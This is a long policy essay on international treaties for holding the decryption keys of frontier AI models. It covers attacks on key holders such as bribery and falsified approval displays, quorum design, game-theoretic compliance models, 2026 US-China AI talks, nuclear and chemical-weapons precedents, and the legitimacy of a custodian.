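In May 2025 the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase disclosed that criminals had bribed some of its overseas customer-support workers to copy customers' personal details. The criminals wanted to impersonate Coinbase and trick customers into handing over their money. They also demanded $20 million from Coinbase to keep quiet. The company refused to pay and instead offered a $20 million reward for information leading to the criminals' arrest. The support workers could not sell customers' private keys because they had no access to them.

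The separation of duties worked, but the bribers still got useful information. A clerk at a key custodian might know which officers were on duty, where they lived and which data centres were due for an update, which would help someone plan a more serious attack. A state could also afford much larger bribes than a criminal gang. If a model had cost a billion dollars to train, bribing six officers with $10 million each would add only 6% to that. Good salaries would not match such an offer, but an officer who knew that five others also had to accept might reasonably fear that one of them would report it.

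In February 2025, thieves stole about $1.5 billion in the cryptocurrency ether from another exchange, Bybit, without the help of a corrupt employee. The FBI held North Korea responsible. Several authorized people had to sign before Bybit could move the money. The attackers had altered the software that displayed the transaction, so the signers saw a routine transfer while approving a change that gave the thieves control of the wallet.

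The attackers did not have to steal any signer's key, because the signers themselves gave the required number of approvals. A treaty's key holders could make the same mistake. Six states might each see a request to load the hospital program in a familiar data centre, while the message their devices actually processed named a different program. Requiring nine approvals instead of six would not help if all nine holders saw the same false display.

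Independent displays would make this much harder. Each state would write its own software to read the request, run it on a separate device and show its officer which model, program and machine the approval covered. An attacker would then have to defeat at least six different systems. Officers could not recognize a program from its fingerprint, which is a long string of characters, so each state would also need a list matching fingerprints to names. Each state would have to keep its own list, because falsifying a shared one could mislead every officer. Like extra signatures on a log, independent displays would not expose a forged attestation.

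### Which defences work against which pressure?

The ratings in this table are inferences from the cases above. Nobody has tried these defences together at a body that holds keys for rival states.

| Defence | Pressure on leaders | Host state or supplier | Infiltration | Bribery or deception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quorum across rival blocs | Strong against release; weak against refusal | Strong against release if the blocs use different suppliers | Strong unless all holders share a compromised device | Strong against bribes; useless if all see one false display |
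| Dispersed sites | Little effect | Strong against seizure; weak against sanctions | More sites to guard | More staff whom someone could bribe |
| Legal immunity | Useful in states that honour it | Useful against court orders; useless against another state's sanctions | None | None, and it may protect a corrupt officer |
| Staff rotation | Limits the value of winning over one official | None | Shortens an agent's access but creates new openings | Shortens a corrupt officer's usefulness |
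| Independent displays | None | Useful if a supplier has tampered with the usual software | Useful against altered requests | Strong against deception; none against bribes |
| Share refreshing | None | None against an order to release | Strong against slow theft if the intruder has gone | Makes a share sold last year worthless |
| Public logs | Expose a forced release but not the threat | Expose a forced release unless the host can suppress notices | Miss any key copied without a request | Help investigators afterwards |

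Immunity works only where governments accept it. A willing host can protect officials, as the Dutch government did by refusing to extradite the ICC's, but neither the host nor the court's legal status kept Khan's British bank accounts open. Immunity also makes it harder to punish an officer who has sold a key share, so the parties would need a way to lift it.

Share refreshing stops an attacker who steals shares one at a time, but not one who can give orders. If a powerful state persuaded six governments to cooperate, all six would use their current shares, however recently they had refreshed them.

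A log that names the holders who approved each release lets a coercer see whether its threats worked. So do checks that identify a holder who sends a false partial result, though these are desirable for other reasons. Without them, a frightened officer could pretend to comply and secretly spoil the release. Designers of voting systems face the same conflict, because a receipt that lets voters check their votes also lets them prove to a coercer how they voted. The log could record only that enough holders had approved and keep their names sealed for a few months, but the other parties would then have to wait just as long to find out which holders had broken the treaty.

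### Forced release and forced refusal

In a six-of-nine scheme, an attacker must control six key holders to force a release but only four to block one. Raising the quorum to seven changes these numbers to seven and three. With nine holders, the two numbers always add up to ten, so changing the quorum makes one attack harder and the other easier.

Spreading the shares across rival blocs makes a release harder to force but a refusal easier. Suppose that three blocs have three holders each, and that a release needs two holders from every bloc. The states could arrange this by dividing the key into three parts, all of them necessary, and then dividing each bloc's part by a two-of-three scheme. To force a release, a coercer would need six holders, the same number as if any six of the nine could release the key, but two would have to come from each bloc, including the one most hostile to it. To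 force a refusal, it would need only two holders in any one bloc, instead of any four of the nine. The leading state in a bloc could probably arrange that by asking an ally.

The three-bloc rule seems right for a model that could help someone build a biological weapon, because a lock-out can be reversed but a theft cannot. But for a model that a country's hospitals use every day, the rule would let each bloc threaten patient care in the others, and a government might do so in a dispute over tariffs or territory.

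The parties could reduce this problem by requiring fewer holders to renew an approval than to grant one. They might require six of nine holders to approve a new program or site, but only three to renew it. A coercer who wanted to shut down the hospitals would have to stop seven holders from renewing. But cutting off a state that had broken the treaty would also take seven refusals, so that state would need only three friendly holders to keep its model running.

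### Why holders would not fail independently

The estimate that a six-of-nine scheme has a yearly theft risk of 0.00006 assumes that each share leaks independently. That is a fair assumption for accidents and careless employees, but not for a state that wants a particular key, because the state would choose its targets together and keep trying until it had six shares.

Suppose that each share still has an average 0.1 chance of leaking per year, but that all the risk comes from one hostile state that mounts a serious campaign in one year out of eight. In a campaign year, the state has a 0.8 chance of obtaining each share and about a 91% chance of obtaining at least six. The average chance of theft per year is therefore 0.11, nearly 1,800 times the earlier estimate, even though each share's average chance of leaking is the same.

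The cases suggest several ways failures could become linked. The ICC's staff, banks and software suppliers were separate, but a single set of US sanctions affected all of them. Crypto AG's customers were linked only by the machines they had bought. Bybit's signers all trusted the same display. Governments also watch one another. A state asked to refuse a release may find it harder to resist the request once two of its allies have agreed, much as 43 states found it convenient to abstain in the vote on Bustani's removal.

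Before choosing the holders for a six-of-nine scheme, the parties could list, for each powerful state, every candidate it could seriously pressure through trade, military protection, banking or equipment. No state should have six or more of the chosen holders on its list, because it could then force a release. Ideally, none would have more than three, because four holders can block a release. The parties could probably meet the first condition by including countries from rival alliances. The second would be much harder for the United States, because its list would include any holder that needed dollars, American chips or American software to operate. Holders could shorten that list by keeping spare parts, software they can maintain themselves and a year's budget in several currencies, so that they could operate for many months after being cut off.

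## Why might leading AI states refuse to let outsiders hold their keys?

The United States could put pressure on many possible key holders, but it might still refuse to let any of them hold the keys to its own models. China might refuse too. No government appears to have received a formal request for its model keys, so the best evidence of how the two countries would respond is what they now do with AI and how leading states reacted when others wanted to control their nuclear weapons or inspect their chemical plants.

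### What a leading state would give up

One reason would be military, since a government would be reluctant to let outsiders decide when it could load a model that is good at breaking into networks. In July 2026, British and American government testers tried AI models on a simulated corporate network that a human expert would need about 20 hours to break through. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that the leading American models completed 28.5 of the 32 steps on average, and the strongest finished six or seven times in ten. Kimi K3 averaged 17 steps and finished once in ten attempts. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards, so ordinary customers would not get the same results, but a government might.

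US officials say they want to stay ahead. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who negotiated with China on AI in 2026, called the American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that President Trump was reluctant to add new guardrails for the same reason. Under a treaty that locked both countries' models, the United States would still have its lead but would need the keyholders' permission to use it, and China could catch up during any delay.

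Delays in approval would also cost developers money. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that the cost of leading models grows by a factor of two to three and a half each year. A developer has to recover that cost before a competitor releases a better model. If a custodian took three months to approve a new version, the developer could lose much of the period in which customers would pay extra for it.

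A government might worry even more about being locked out during a crisis. Aarne and Petrie describe how this could happen under their scheme, in which every approver must sign each update to the rules on controlled chips. An approver that secretly found a way around the limits on its own chips could refuse to sign the next update. When the old one expired, everyone else's chips would lock while its own kept working. A state that held a share of its rivals' model keys could do the same if it had kept an unlocked copy of its own model.

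Each remedy has a weakness. If any one approver could extend the old rules, no approver could shut down the others, but a state could publicly agree to stricter rules and secretly extend the old ones in its own data centres. If an extension needed majority approval and there were only three approvers, two could withhold approval until the third met their demands. Aarne and Petrie also consider a permanent set of basic rules that would always allow small computations. The equivalent under a custody treaty might be a weaker model that hospitals could run without a key. But Aarne and Petrie expect that major states would still find it unacceptable to be shut out of frontier research indefinitely.

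Custody would expose secrets as well. The custodian would learn from ordinary key releases which programs run where and how often. Checking that no unencrypted copy exists would reveal far more, because inspectors would have to search laboratories whose training methods are worth stealing and perhaps military data centres whose locations are secret.

A state might also distrust the custodian's equipment. Aarne and Petrie mention speculation that the NSA deliberately weakened two American encryption standards, DES and a random-number generator called Dual_EC_DRBG. They think a detailed international review of an existing design could settle most such worries, but that a sufficiently suspicious state might insist on a new design, with the partners justifying every choice to each other.

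Finally, a state has to believe that its rival has declared every model. Weights fit on a hard drive, so inspectors can't prove that nobody has hidden any. Suppose a government thinks it as likely as not that its rival has a hidden model, and that inspectors would find such a model 60% of the time. If they search and find nothing, the chance that one exists falls from 50% to 29%:

(0.5 × 0.4) / (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5) = 0.29

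A second, independent search that also found nothing would lower the risk to 14%. A government that had locked up its own best model would have to accept that remaining risk.

### The export controls of June 2026

The US government has shown that it can cut off access to a model without anyone else's agreement. In June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic to obtain licences before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person, including foreigners living in the United States. Woodward and Rogoyski report that Anthropic had no quick way to tell foreign users from American ones, so it switched both models off worldwide. Companies and public bodies in allied countries lost access without notice and had no remedy under their contracts. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) dates the withdrawal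 to 12 June and the models' return to 1 July.

If Washington can stop a company from serving foreigners whenever it likes, it has a reason to refuse international custody. Sharing a key with other states would add little to its control over American models and would take away its freedom to act alone.

For countries that depend on American models, the same episode is an argument for custody. Woodward and Rogoyski, academics at the University of Surrey, call the United States and China "producer states" and everyone else, to varying degrees, "dependent states". The two producers control about 90% of the computing power used to develop and run frontier models. Woodward and Rogoyski advise dependent states to negotiate guarantees of access, run models on computers they control, keep open-weight models in reserve and pool their resources regionally. They do not speak for any government, but their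 advice suggests what dependent states might want from a treaty. A producer state might refuse custody because a custodian with a duty to release keys could guarantee access to a model stored in another country's data centre, and Washington could not withdraw that access alone.

Domestic law could also restrict the transfer of keys. Under the US Export Administration Regulations, a company that needs a licence to release a technology to a foreigner generally also needs one to hand over a decryption key that it knows will release that technology. Under an order like the one in June, a developer might therefore need a licence to give a key to a custodian with foreign officers. The government could grant an exemption for the treaty, but it could presumably revoke it.

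### What the United States and China agreed in 2026

The US and Chinese governments have begun to talk about AI, but their announcements fall far short of key custody. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that, after Trump visited Beijing in May, China's foreign ministry said the two presidents had agreed on talks between their governments. The agreement promised to end a two-year freeze in direct talks on AI safety, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. American accounts were more reserved. CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* inferred from Trump's remarks that the leaders had discussed little about AI beyond shared safety standards. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* quotes Bessent as saying that the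 countries would "set up a protocol" to keep models away from non-state actors.

At a September summit in Washington, the US and China agreed to hold a regular dialogue, with a meeting due by November, and to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported that the Chinese statement was a single page with few details. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) noted that it was unclear which incidents would count or what each side would have to tell the other.

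The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Beforehand, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release. Afterwards, he announced that they had agreed to keep humans involved in any military decision that uses AI, and not to let AI launch major operations on its own. In 2024, Xi and President Biden had stated only that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither side has explained how the new pledge would work.

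China's official account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), says that Xi called for more coordination against AI's safety risks and for AI to remain under human control, but it does not mention the military pledge. Neither government's account mentions key custody or inspections. The same day, Trump told the other leaders in Shenzhen that he opposed "any form of robust regulation or anything to control and stifle SI" ("super intelligence", his term for AI) (IANS, *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks*, 2026).

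China's Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 suggests what it might object to. The initiative calls on countries to respect one another's sovereignty when they supply AI products, and a custodian that could switch off Chinese models would fit badly with that principle. But the initiative also opposes technological monopolies and coercive measures that one country imposes alone, so an arrangement that stopped Washington from cutting off other countries might appeal to China. China would also have to stop its companies from publishing the weights of any model it agreed to encrypt.

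Researchers from the two countries are working on the less ambitious problem of verifying commitments. Five days after the Shenzhen meeting, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) argued in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* that verification could let the two governments cooperate on more cross-border risks, because each would be more confident that the other was keeping its word.

### The Baruch Plan and the problem of who goes first

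In June 1946 the United States offered to put its most powerful technology under international control. Bernard Baruch, its delegate to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission, proposed an authority that would own or manage every dangerous stage of atomic energy production, from uranium mines onwards, and license and inspect the rest. Once the system was working, the United States would stop making atomic bombs, dispose of those it had and hand over its knowledge of how to make them. No country could veto the punishment of a violator.

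The Soviet Union objected to the order of these steps. It would have had to admit inspectors and give up any bomb programme at the start, while the United States kept its bombs until it was satisfied with the controls. Five days after Baruch spoke, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed banning atomic weapons first and destroying all existing bombs within three months, with detailed controls to follow. The United States refused to disarm without a way to verify that the ban was being kept.

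Soviet officials also expected the authority to have a majority friendly to Washington, and they saw foreign ownership and inspection of their industry as an attack on their sovereignty. They insisted on keeping the veto. At the end of December the commission voted ten to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, to approve a report based on the American plan, but the plan got no further. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

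Historians disagree about whether better terms could have saved the Baruch Plan. Stalin was already building a bomb and might have refused any terms that stopped the work. Dean Acheson, who had overseen an earlier version of the proposal, thought Baruch's insistence that no country be able to veto punishment for violations made agreement less likely.

A key treaty could run into the same dispute over timing. Inspectors would have to search for hidden models before anyone could trust the locks, so a country that was behind might have to open its laboratories to them while the leader was still using its best model. Even after locking that model, the leader would still have the staff and chips to train another, much as American scientists would still have known how to build a bomb.

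Only the United States had atomic bombs in 1946, so the Soviet Union had nothing similar to lock up in return. Today both the United States and China have advanced models, even if the American ones are better. They could lock up comparable models on the same day.

### How the US Senate limited chemical weapons inspections

Governments can also accept outside control and then attach conditions that weaken it. The US Senate approved the Chemical Weapons Convention on 24 April 1997 by 74 votes to 26, but added 28 conditions. One barred inspectors from sending samples taken in the United States to laboratories abroad. This protected companies' chemical secrets, but it also prevented the inspectorate from using its usual network of foreign laboratories to check a suspicious American result.

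Another condition required the US authorities to obtain a warrant before inspectors could enter a site whose owner had refused them entry. For a challenge inspection, which one member can demand when it suspects another of cheating, the authorities needed a criminal warrant based on probable cause, and a foreign government's suspicion might not be enough to establish that.

The 1998 US law that implemented the Chemical Weapons Convention allows the president to refuse any inspection that might threaten national security. The convention has no such exception, and only a three-quarters vote of the OPCW's Executive Council can stop a challenge inspection. No member requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years, so nobody knows what would happen if a president used this power.

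If the Senate took the same view of a custody treaty, it might require every share of an American model's key to stay in the United States and let the president block any inspection. If China copied those conditions, each state would hold all of its own key shares, and the treaty would no longer restrict either state. The OECD's 1997 exemption for national secrets would have had a similar effect. But senators approved the convention even though it allowed inspectors on American soil, so they may object less to foreign visitors than to letting sensitive material leave the country.

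### When would a state keep its promise?

Aarne and Petrie use a simple game to work out when two rival powers would keep to an agreement on AI. Each power either complies or secretly cheats. If one catches the other cheating, it abandons the agreement as well, and the two race without restrictions. The result depends on four quantities:

- U(C), the value to each power of both complying, which they set at 1
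- U(W), the value of winning a race without a catastrophe
- P(doom), the probability that a race ends in catastrophe for both powers
- P(W | D), the probability that the first to cheat wins, if there is no catastrophe

Losing the race and a catastrophe are each worth 0, so the expected value of cheating is U(W) × (1 − P(doom)) × P(W | D). If this is less than 1, neither power gains by cheating, and the agreement is stable.

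In Aarne and Petrie's main example, winning is worth 1.5 and the probability of catastrophe is 0.1. Cheating is then worth 1.35 times the cheat's chance of winning, so the agreement holds as long as that chance is below 74%. They think a good monitoring system would usually catch a violation early enough to keep the chance below that.

The example depends on rough judgments. The 0.1 is based on a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine learning researchers, in which the median respondent gave at least a 5% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. Aarne and Petrie raised the figure because an uncontrolled race would be more dangerous than the average future. The 1.5 is a compromise between the values that different states might place on winning. A state that valued territory and resources in proportion to their amount might choose a number between 2 and 10, while a state content with what it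 has might choose one close to 1.

Small changes in these numbers matter a great deal. The table gives the highest chance of winning at which a would-be cheat still does better by complying, calculated from their formula:

| Value of winning, U(W) | P(doom) = 0.05 | P(doom) = 0.1 | P(doom) = 0.2 | P(doom) = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.88 | 0.93 | Always stable | Always stable |
| 1.5 | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.83 | Always stable |
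| 2 | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.83 |
| 3 | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.42 | 0.56 |

Where the figure is below 0.5, cheating pays even if it brings no head start. The "always stable" cases are those in which P(doom) is greater than 1 − 1/U(W). (Aarne and Petrie give this threshold as 1/U(W), which matches their own formula only when U(W) is 2.)

The same formula can show whether a leading state would join. Suppose the leader has an 80% chance of winning a race, winning is worth 2 and P(doom) is 0.1. Staying out is worth 1.44 to the leader, so it would refuse an agreement worth 1. Aarne and Petrie suggest that the weaker side could offer concessions. It would get only 0.36 from a race, so it could give up as much as 0.64 without being worse off than in a race, which is more than the 0.44 the leader needs. China might, for example, guarantee the rare-earth supplies that Washington has complained about. But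 if winning were worth 3, the leader would need 1.16 and the weaker side could spare only 0.46, so no such bargain would be possible.

The model leaves out several things that matter for custody. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that a state would probably rather lose to a human rival than be destroyed by AI. If losing were worth 0.3 instead of 0, the threshold in their main example would fall from 0.74 to 0.68.

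The model also treats the value of complying as certain, although the rival may already be cheating. In the main example, the results depend on the rival's behavior if the first state to cheat has a 65% chance of winning. Against an honest rival, complying is worth 1 and cheating 0.88. Against a cheating rival, complying is worth only 0.47, while cheating too is worth 0.68 if each state then has an even chance of winning. A state should then cheat if it thinks the chance that its rival is cheating is above 38%. The government in the earlier example would cheat because it saw a 50% chance of a hidden model. After one search that found nothing, its estimate would fall to 29%, and it would comply.

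The model also has no custodian. If custody had a 10% chance of failing so badly that a state got nothing from the agreement, complying would be worth 0.9, and the threshold would drop to 0.67. The game has only two players, so it leaves out both dependent states and the companies that might lobby their governments to leave the agreement.

Aarne and Petrie compare agreements that only monitor chips with agreements that also lock them. If a state cheats under monitoring alone, its rivals can respond quickly because their chips are unrestricted, although the race that follows could be very fast and dangerous. If a state defeats a lock, it may gain a larger advantage because its rivals' chips are still restricted. Key custody would have the same weakness as locks, because a state with a hidden copy could use its model while its rivals waited for permission to use theirs.

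### Holding each other's keys

Reciprocal custody would give each rival leverage over the other. The United States and China would each encrypt a model, keep the encrypted file at home and split its master key into two shares, both needed to decrypt the model. The owner would hold one share and the rival would hold the other, so each state could load its own model only with the other's help. Neither would receive the other's weights, and they would not have to find a neutral custodian. If one refused a legitimate request, the other could retaliate.

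Letting both sides lock their models at the same moment would answer the main Soviet complaint of 1946. The arrangement would work best if both depended equally on their models. Suppose that losing its model would cost the United States $5 billion a week and China $1 billion. China could threaten a mutual shutdown during a trade dispute, and the United States would have more reason to give in. The two governments could even this out by locking several Chinese models in exchange for one American model, but they would have to agree on what each was worth.

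If the two states' permissions expired on different dates, the one with more time left would also be tempted to act first in a crisis. For example, if American permissions had 29 days left and Chinese ones expired tomorrow, the United States could refuse to renew China's and keep using its own model for four weeks after China lost access, even if China refused to renew in return. A shared device could renew both states' permissions or neither, so a state that refused would immediately put its own access at risk.

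A hidden copy would still undermine reciprocal custody, because a state that had one could refuse to release its rival's key and lose little if its rival did the same. The arrangement might therefore reassure governments about the custodian, but not about undeclared models. Dependent states would also have no say, and the two powers could agree to release both models for uses that everyone else feared.

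### A guaranteed veto, a seal at home or a small start

A treaty with more members could instead guarantee each leading state enough shares to block any release. For example, the United States and China could hold four shares each and seven other states one each, with twelve of the fifteen shares needed for a release. Any release would then require both powers and at least four of the other seven states. This would address the fear that a hostile majority might unlock a state's model and give it away.

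Requiring both powers to consent would make the fear of a lock-out worse, because each could also block the other. If each holder has a 0.1 chance of being unavailable, as assumed earlier, the chance of a lock-out would be 0.19, compared with 0.008 for nine equal holders and a quorum of six. A state could avoid this risk only if it could unlock its model alone, and then the key would not restrict it.

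Custody at home under foreign seal would deliberately let the owner break in and use its model in an emergency, but every other party would know. A device holding the complete key would stay on the owner's territory, in a room with foreign seals, cameras and an alarm. It would normally release the key only under the treaty's rules. Most secure devices erase their keys when someone forces them open, but this one would keep the key and raise the alarm.

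Such a seal cannot prevent a violation, but it might deter one. If rivals kept their own keys under the same arrangement, they could unlock their models as soon as the alarm sounded, so the first state to break a seal would get almost no head start. With the values in Aarne and Petrie's main example and even odds of winning, breaking the seal would be worth 0.68, compared with 1 for complying. If winning were worth 2, breaking the seal would be worth 0.9, still less than complying, but this would no longer hold if winning were worth 3.

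The alarm would have to be reliable, though. A power cut could be mistaken for a break-in, and rivals might respond by unlocking their own models. If the treaty gave inspectors 24 hours to investigate first, a real violator would gain a day's lead. Even so, this design seems the easiest for a leading state to accept. It would keep the key on American soil, as senators might demand, and give a president a way to end a lock-out.

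The parties could also begin with a few models that neither government wants outsiders to have, such as one unusually good at designing viruses. In May, Bessent aimed to keep models from non-state actors, which suggests a shared interest. Both governments could test the equipment against thieves before relying on it against each other. A lock-out would do limited harm if no hospital or army depended on the models. However, each state might offer only models it no longer needed.

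A government might also refuse to hand over the key to even one old model if it expected the custodian to demand the keys to its newest ones later. Aarne and Petrie describe a possible safeguard for chips, called a ratchet, under which rules can only become more permissive. A custody treaty could similarly let its parties remove models from the list of restricted models but never add one without the owner's consent. That might persuade a cautious state to join, but if one of its unlisted models later turned out to be dangerous, the other parties could not make it hand over the key.

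## What would make a key-holding authority legitimate, and to whom would it answer?

Even a treaty that satisfied the leading AI states could leave many other people subject to a custodian they had never agreed to. A hospital in a country that never signed might lose access to a model because of a vote by foreign officials, and its managers could reasonably ask why they should accept the result. *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (Buchanan and Keohane, 2006) distinguishes two senses of legitimacy. An institution is legitimate in the sociological sense if people widely believe it has the right to rule, and in the normative sense if it actually has that right. A key custodian would need both, because it would have no moral claim on the hospital's compliance unless it had the right to rule, and governments might stop paying for it or protecting its sites if that right were not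 widely believed in.

### A standard for global institutions

Buchanan, a philosopher, and Keohane, a political scientist, reject three simple standards of legitimacy. The consent of states is not enough, because a government that abuses its own citizens cannot confer legitimacy, and requiring every state to consent would give tyrannies a veto. The consent of democratic states counts for more, but a weak democracy may have no real choice about joining, and democracies tend to neglect foreigners' interests. Global democracy is not feasible because there is no worldwide political community to practise it.

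Forethought's plan would leave weak states little choice, because it would shut countries out of AI-related trade unless they stopped training frontier models. A small democracy that gave in to this threat would have consented only in a limited sense.

Buchanan and Keohane's Complex Standard presumes that an institution is illegitimate unless democracies that respect rights continue to consent to it. It also sets three substantive conditions and requires openness to outside criticism. An institution that falls short on one condition may still be legitimate if the alternatives are bad enough.

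China is a hard case for this standard, which gives the consent of an undemocratic government little moral weight. China's agreement would still matter, because custody could not work without its cooperation in restricting Chinese models. The treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues would start with a council of only the United States and China, and would need the continuing support of other democracies to overcome the presumption.

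### Applying the standard to a key custodian

The first substantive condition is minimal moral acceptability, which means that an institution must not persist in violating the least controversial human rights, such as those to physical security, liberty and subsistence. A custodian that repeatedly cut off hospitals to win trade disputes would fail this condition. A harder case is a custodian that properly releases a model to a government, which then uses it to track down dissidents. Buchanan and Keohane warn against "duty dumping", or assigning a duty to an institution merely because it could do the job and nobody else is doing it. By that reasoning, a custodian set up to prevent biological attacks would not automatically have to police surveillance. But if it kept renewing permissions that it knew served persecution, it would be contributing to the abuse, and that excuse would be much weaker.

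Under the second condition, comparative benefit, an institution's legitimacy is in doubt if a feasible replacement would do significantly more good and switching to it would not be too disruptive. For key custody, the obvious alternative is AI chips that enforce agreed rules themselves, with no master key to steal. If engineers could build such chips and states trusted them, a body holding spare keys would be hard to justify, so a custodian's claim to legitimacy might be temporary.

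The third condition, integrity, requires an institution to follow its own procedures and pursue its stated goals. Buchanan and Keohane's example of failure is the United Nations Oil-for-Food Programme, which let Iraq sell oil under sanctions to pay for food. Iraq sold $64.2 billion of oil to 248 companies and bought $34.5 billion of humanitarian goods from 3,614 companies. More than half of the companies paid illegal surcharges or kickbacks. A less visible failure, favoritism, seems more likely at a key custodian. The International Monetary Fund, which lends to governments in difficulty, relaxed its own standards in the 1990s for countries with powerful patrons. If a custodian approved 95 of 100 requests from its largest funders and only 60 of 100 similar requests from everyone else, it would have to explain the difference.

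Outsiders could notice such a pattern only if they had the figures. Buchanan and Keohane therefore treat a persistent refusal to provide information as evidence against an institution, much as a buyer would distrust a used-car seller who wouldn't let a mechanic inspect the car. They also want outsiders to be able to challenge the terms of accountability, including who may hold the institution to account. A custodian could publish its grounds for refusal, waiting times and voting rules while keeping its officers' addresses and the locations of military data centres secret.

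Some philosophers would require less for legitimacy. Lefkowitz (2016), in *Democracy, Legitimacy, and Global Governance*, argues that international institutions can have some legitimacy because of the good they do, even if they are neither democratic nor the product of a fair agreement. This argument could support the legitimacy of a custodian that two great powers set up in a hurry after an AI disaster. But it depends on evidence that custody is preventing harm, which a secretive custodian would have trouble providing.

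*Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) argues that people's acceptance of a decision depends on whether it appears reasoned, has an identifiable author and is open to reconsideration. The paper concerns power that people exercise through AI systems, not power over those systems, but this argument applies to both. An automated key service could meet none of these conditions. If a hospital's machine failed attestation, its staff might see only an error code, with nobody to ask what was wrong or whether the approved list was out of date.

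### Which decision rule would be safest?

Aarne and Petrie provide the most detailed comparison of voting rules for shared control of AI, though they focus on rules for AI chips. A treaty on decryption keys would require two kinds of decision. Adding a model to the restricted list is like adopting a new chip rule, because both limit what people may do. Releasing a key lets people use a restricted model, and nobody can undo the release if the weights then leak.

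In Aarne and Petrie's basic design, every approver must sign a change to the chips' rules. Unanimity prevents one group of states from using the rules for its own political ends. But it also lets the approver most willing to take risks set the limit for everyone, because that approver can block any new restriction. If key releases also require unanimity, the most cautious holder decides, because it can block any release.

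Suppose three states would accept at most a 1%, 5% and 10% risk of serious misuse, respectively, and all three estimate a model's risk at 7%. If restricting the model requires unanimity, the third state blocks the restriction and the model stays unrestricted. If the model is already locked and releasing it requires unanimity, the first two states refuse and it stays locked. Under a two-of-three rule, the model would be locked in both cases. A treaty that required unanimity for every decision would therefore tend to preserve the status quo.

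A supermajority rule prevents one objection from causing deadlock, but it lets other states combine against a state that lacks the votes to block them. (Aarne and Petrie put the votes needed to block at *n* − *k*, but if a decision needs *k* of *n* votes, blocking it takes *n* − *k* + 1.) They imagine a coalition slowing down a type of chip that mainly one state uses, or forcing a leading developer to share its technology. Forced sharing would be worse with keys, because an unfair chip rule could later be changed, but a state could not get its model back after a coalition had voted to give itself the weights. The parties could prevent this by requiring the owner's consent before a model goes to anyone new, while letting a supermajority decide whether the owner could keep using it.

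Expiry dates ensure that everyone moves to the latest rules. Aarne and Petrie suggest that the first versions of a chip's software might expire after only a month, so that engineers could fix mistakes quickly, and that later versions might last longer. A treaty on key custody could set expiry dates for permissions and for the list of approved software, but not for a key that someone has already copied. It could also set one for the custodian's mandate. Buchanan and Keohane suggest periodically reaffirming an institution's founding treaty as one way to test whether democratic states still consent.

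When states cannot agree on new rules, extending the old ones prevents a lock-out, but an approver that can extend them alone may secretly keep outdated rules in force. To prevent this, Aarne and Petrie suggest storing each approver's signing key in a tamper-resistant processor that numbers every signature and will not sign two conflicting versions. They leave the details to further research. A custodian could get a similar result by accepting an extension only after it appeared in a log that every party could read. The parties would still have to decide which disagreements justify an extension. A dispute over paperwork might justify letting hospitals keep using a model, but evidence that the model can escape its safeguards would not.

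Scher and colleagues reverse this default for emergencies. The head of their technical body could tighten certain limits at once, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it. Under a key treaty, the director might be allowed to suspend releases for thirty days but never to make one. The treaty should also bar the director from reissuing the suspension when it expires.

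A guaranteed baseline of small computations, which Aarne and Petrie compare to a bill of rights, would limit the damage from any of these rules. It might also include permanent permission to run particular models that authorities had found safe. States might then accept majority voting more readily, because a state that lost a vote would still have its baseline. For model keys, though, permanent permission means giving up control, because the custodian could not withdraw a model if researchers later found a dangerous use for it. A baseline would therefore suit old, well-tested models with narrow uses, and it would help a hospital only if one of those models could do the work.

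### Does shared control disperse power or concentrate it?

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry et al., 2024) suggests requiring several parties' consent to risky training runs, and gives arguments for and against the idea. Shared control disperses power by preventing any one party from imposing a huge risk on the world. But it may also put "enormous power in the hands of every party" that can veto a technical advance.

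*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) gives an older version of the first argument, using two hypothetical laboratories, the Alpha Institute and the Beta Institute. Alpha worries that Beta will take risks with a new technology, so it offers Beta some control over Alpha's use of it in exchange for similar control over Beta's. Each gives up some freedom and gains some safety, as two states would under reciprocal custody.

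*Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (2026) goes further and argues for binding vetoes. It draws on nuclear non-proliferation, export controls and the ethics boards that approve research on people. All three control particular decisions without restricting knowledge. For example, non-proliferation rules restrict uranium enrichment but not the study of uranium chemistry. An authority could likewise refuse to release a key without banning research. The paper's argument for automatic rather than discretionary penalties applies poorly to key custody, because if a false alarm automatically cut off a country's keys, patients could suffer before anyone checked the evidence.

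The main objection is that veto holders may use their power for other purposes, such as extracting concessions from a rival whose hospitals need a model. Sastry and colleagues point to well-meant rules that gave many groups a veto and ended up blocking progress towards the rules' own goals. Aarne and Petrie mention a more favourable view, that every major stakeholder should have a veto because advanced AI could endanger everyone. They find this most workable if the veto covers chips for AI research, while chips that run existing systems keep a guaranteed baseline.

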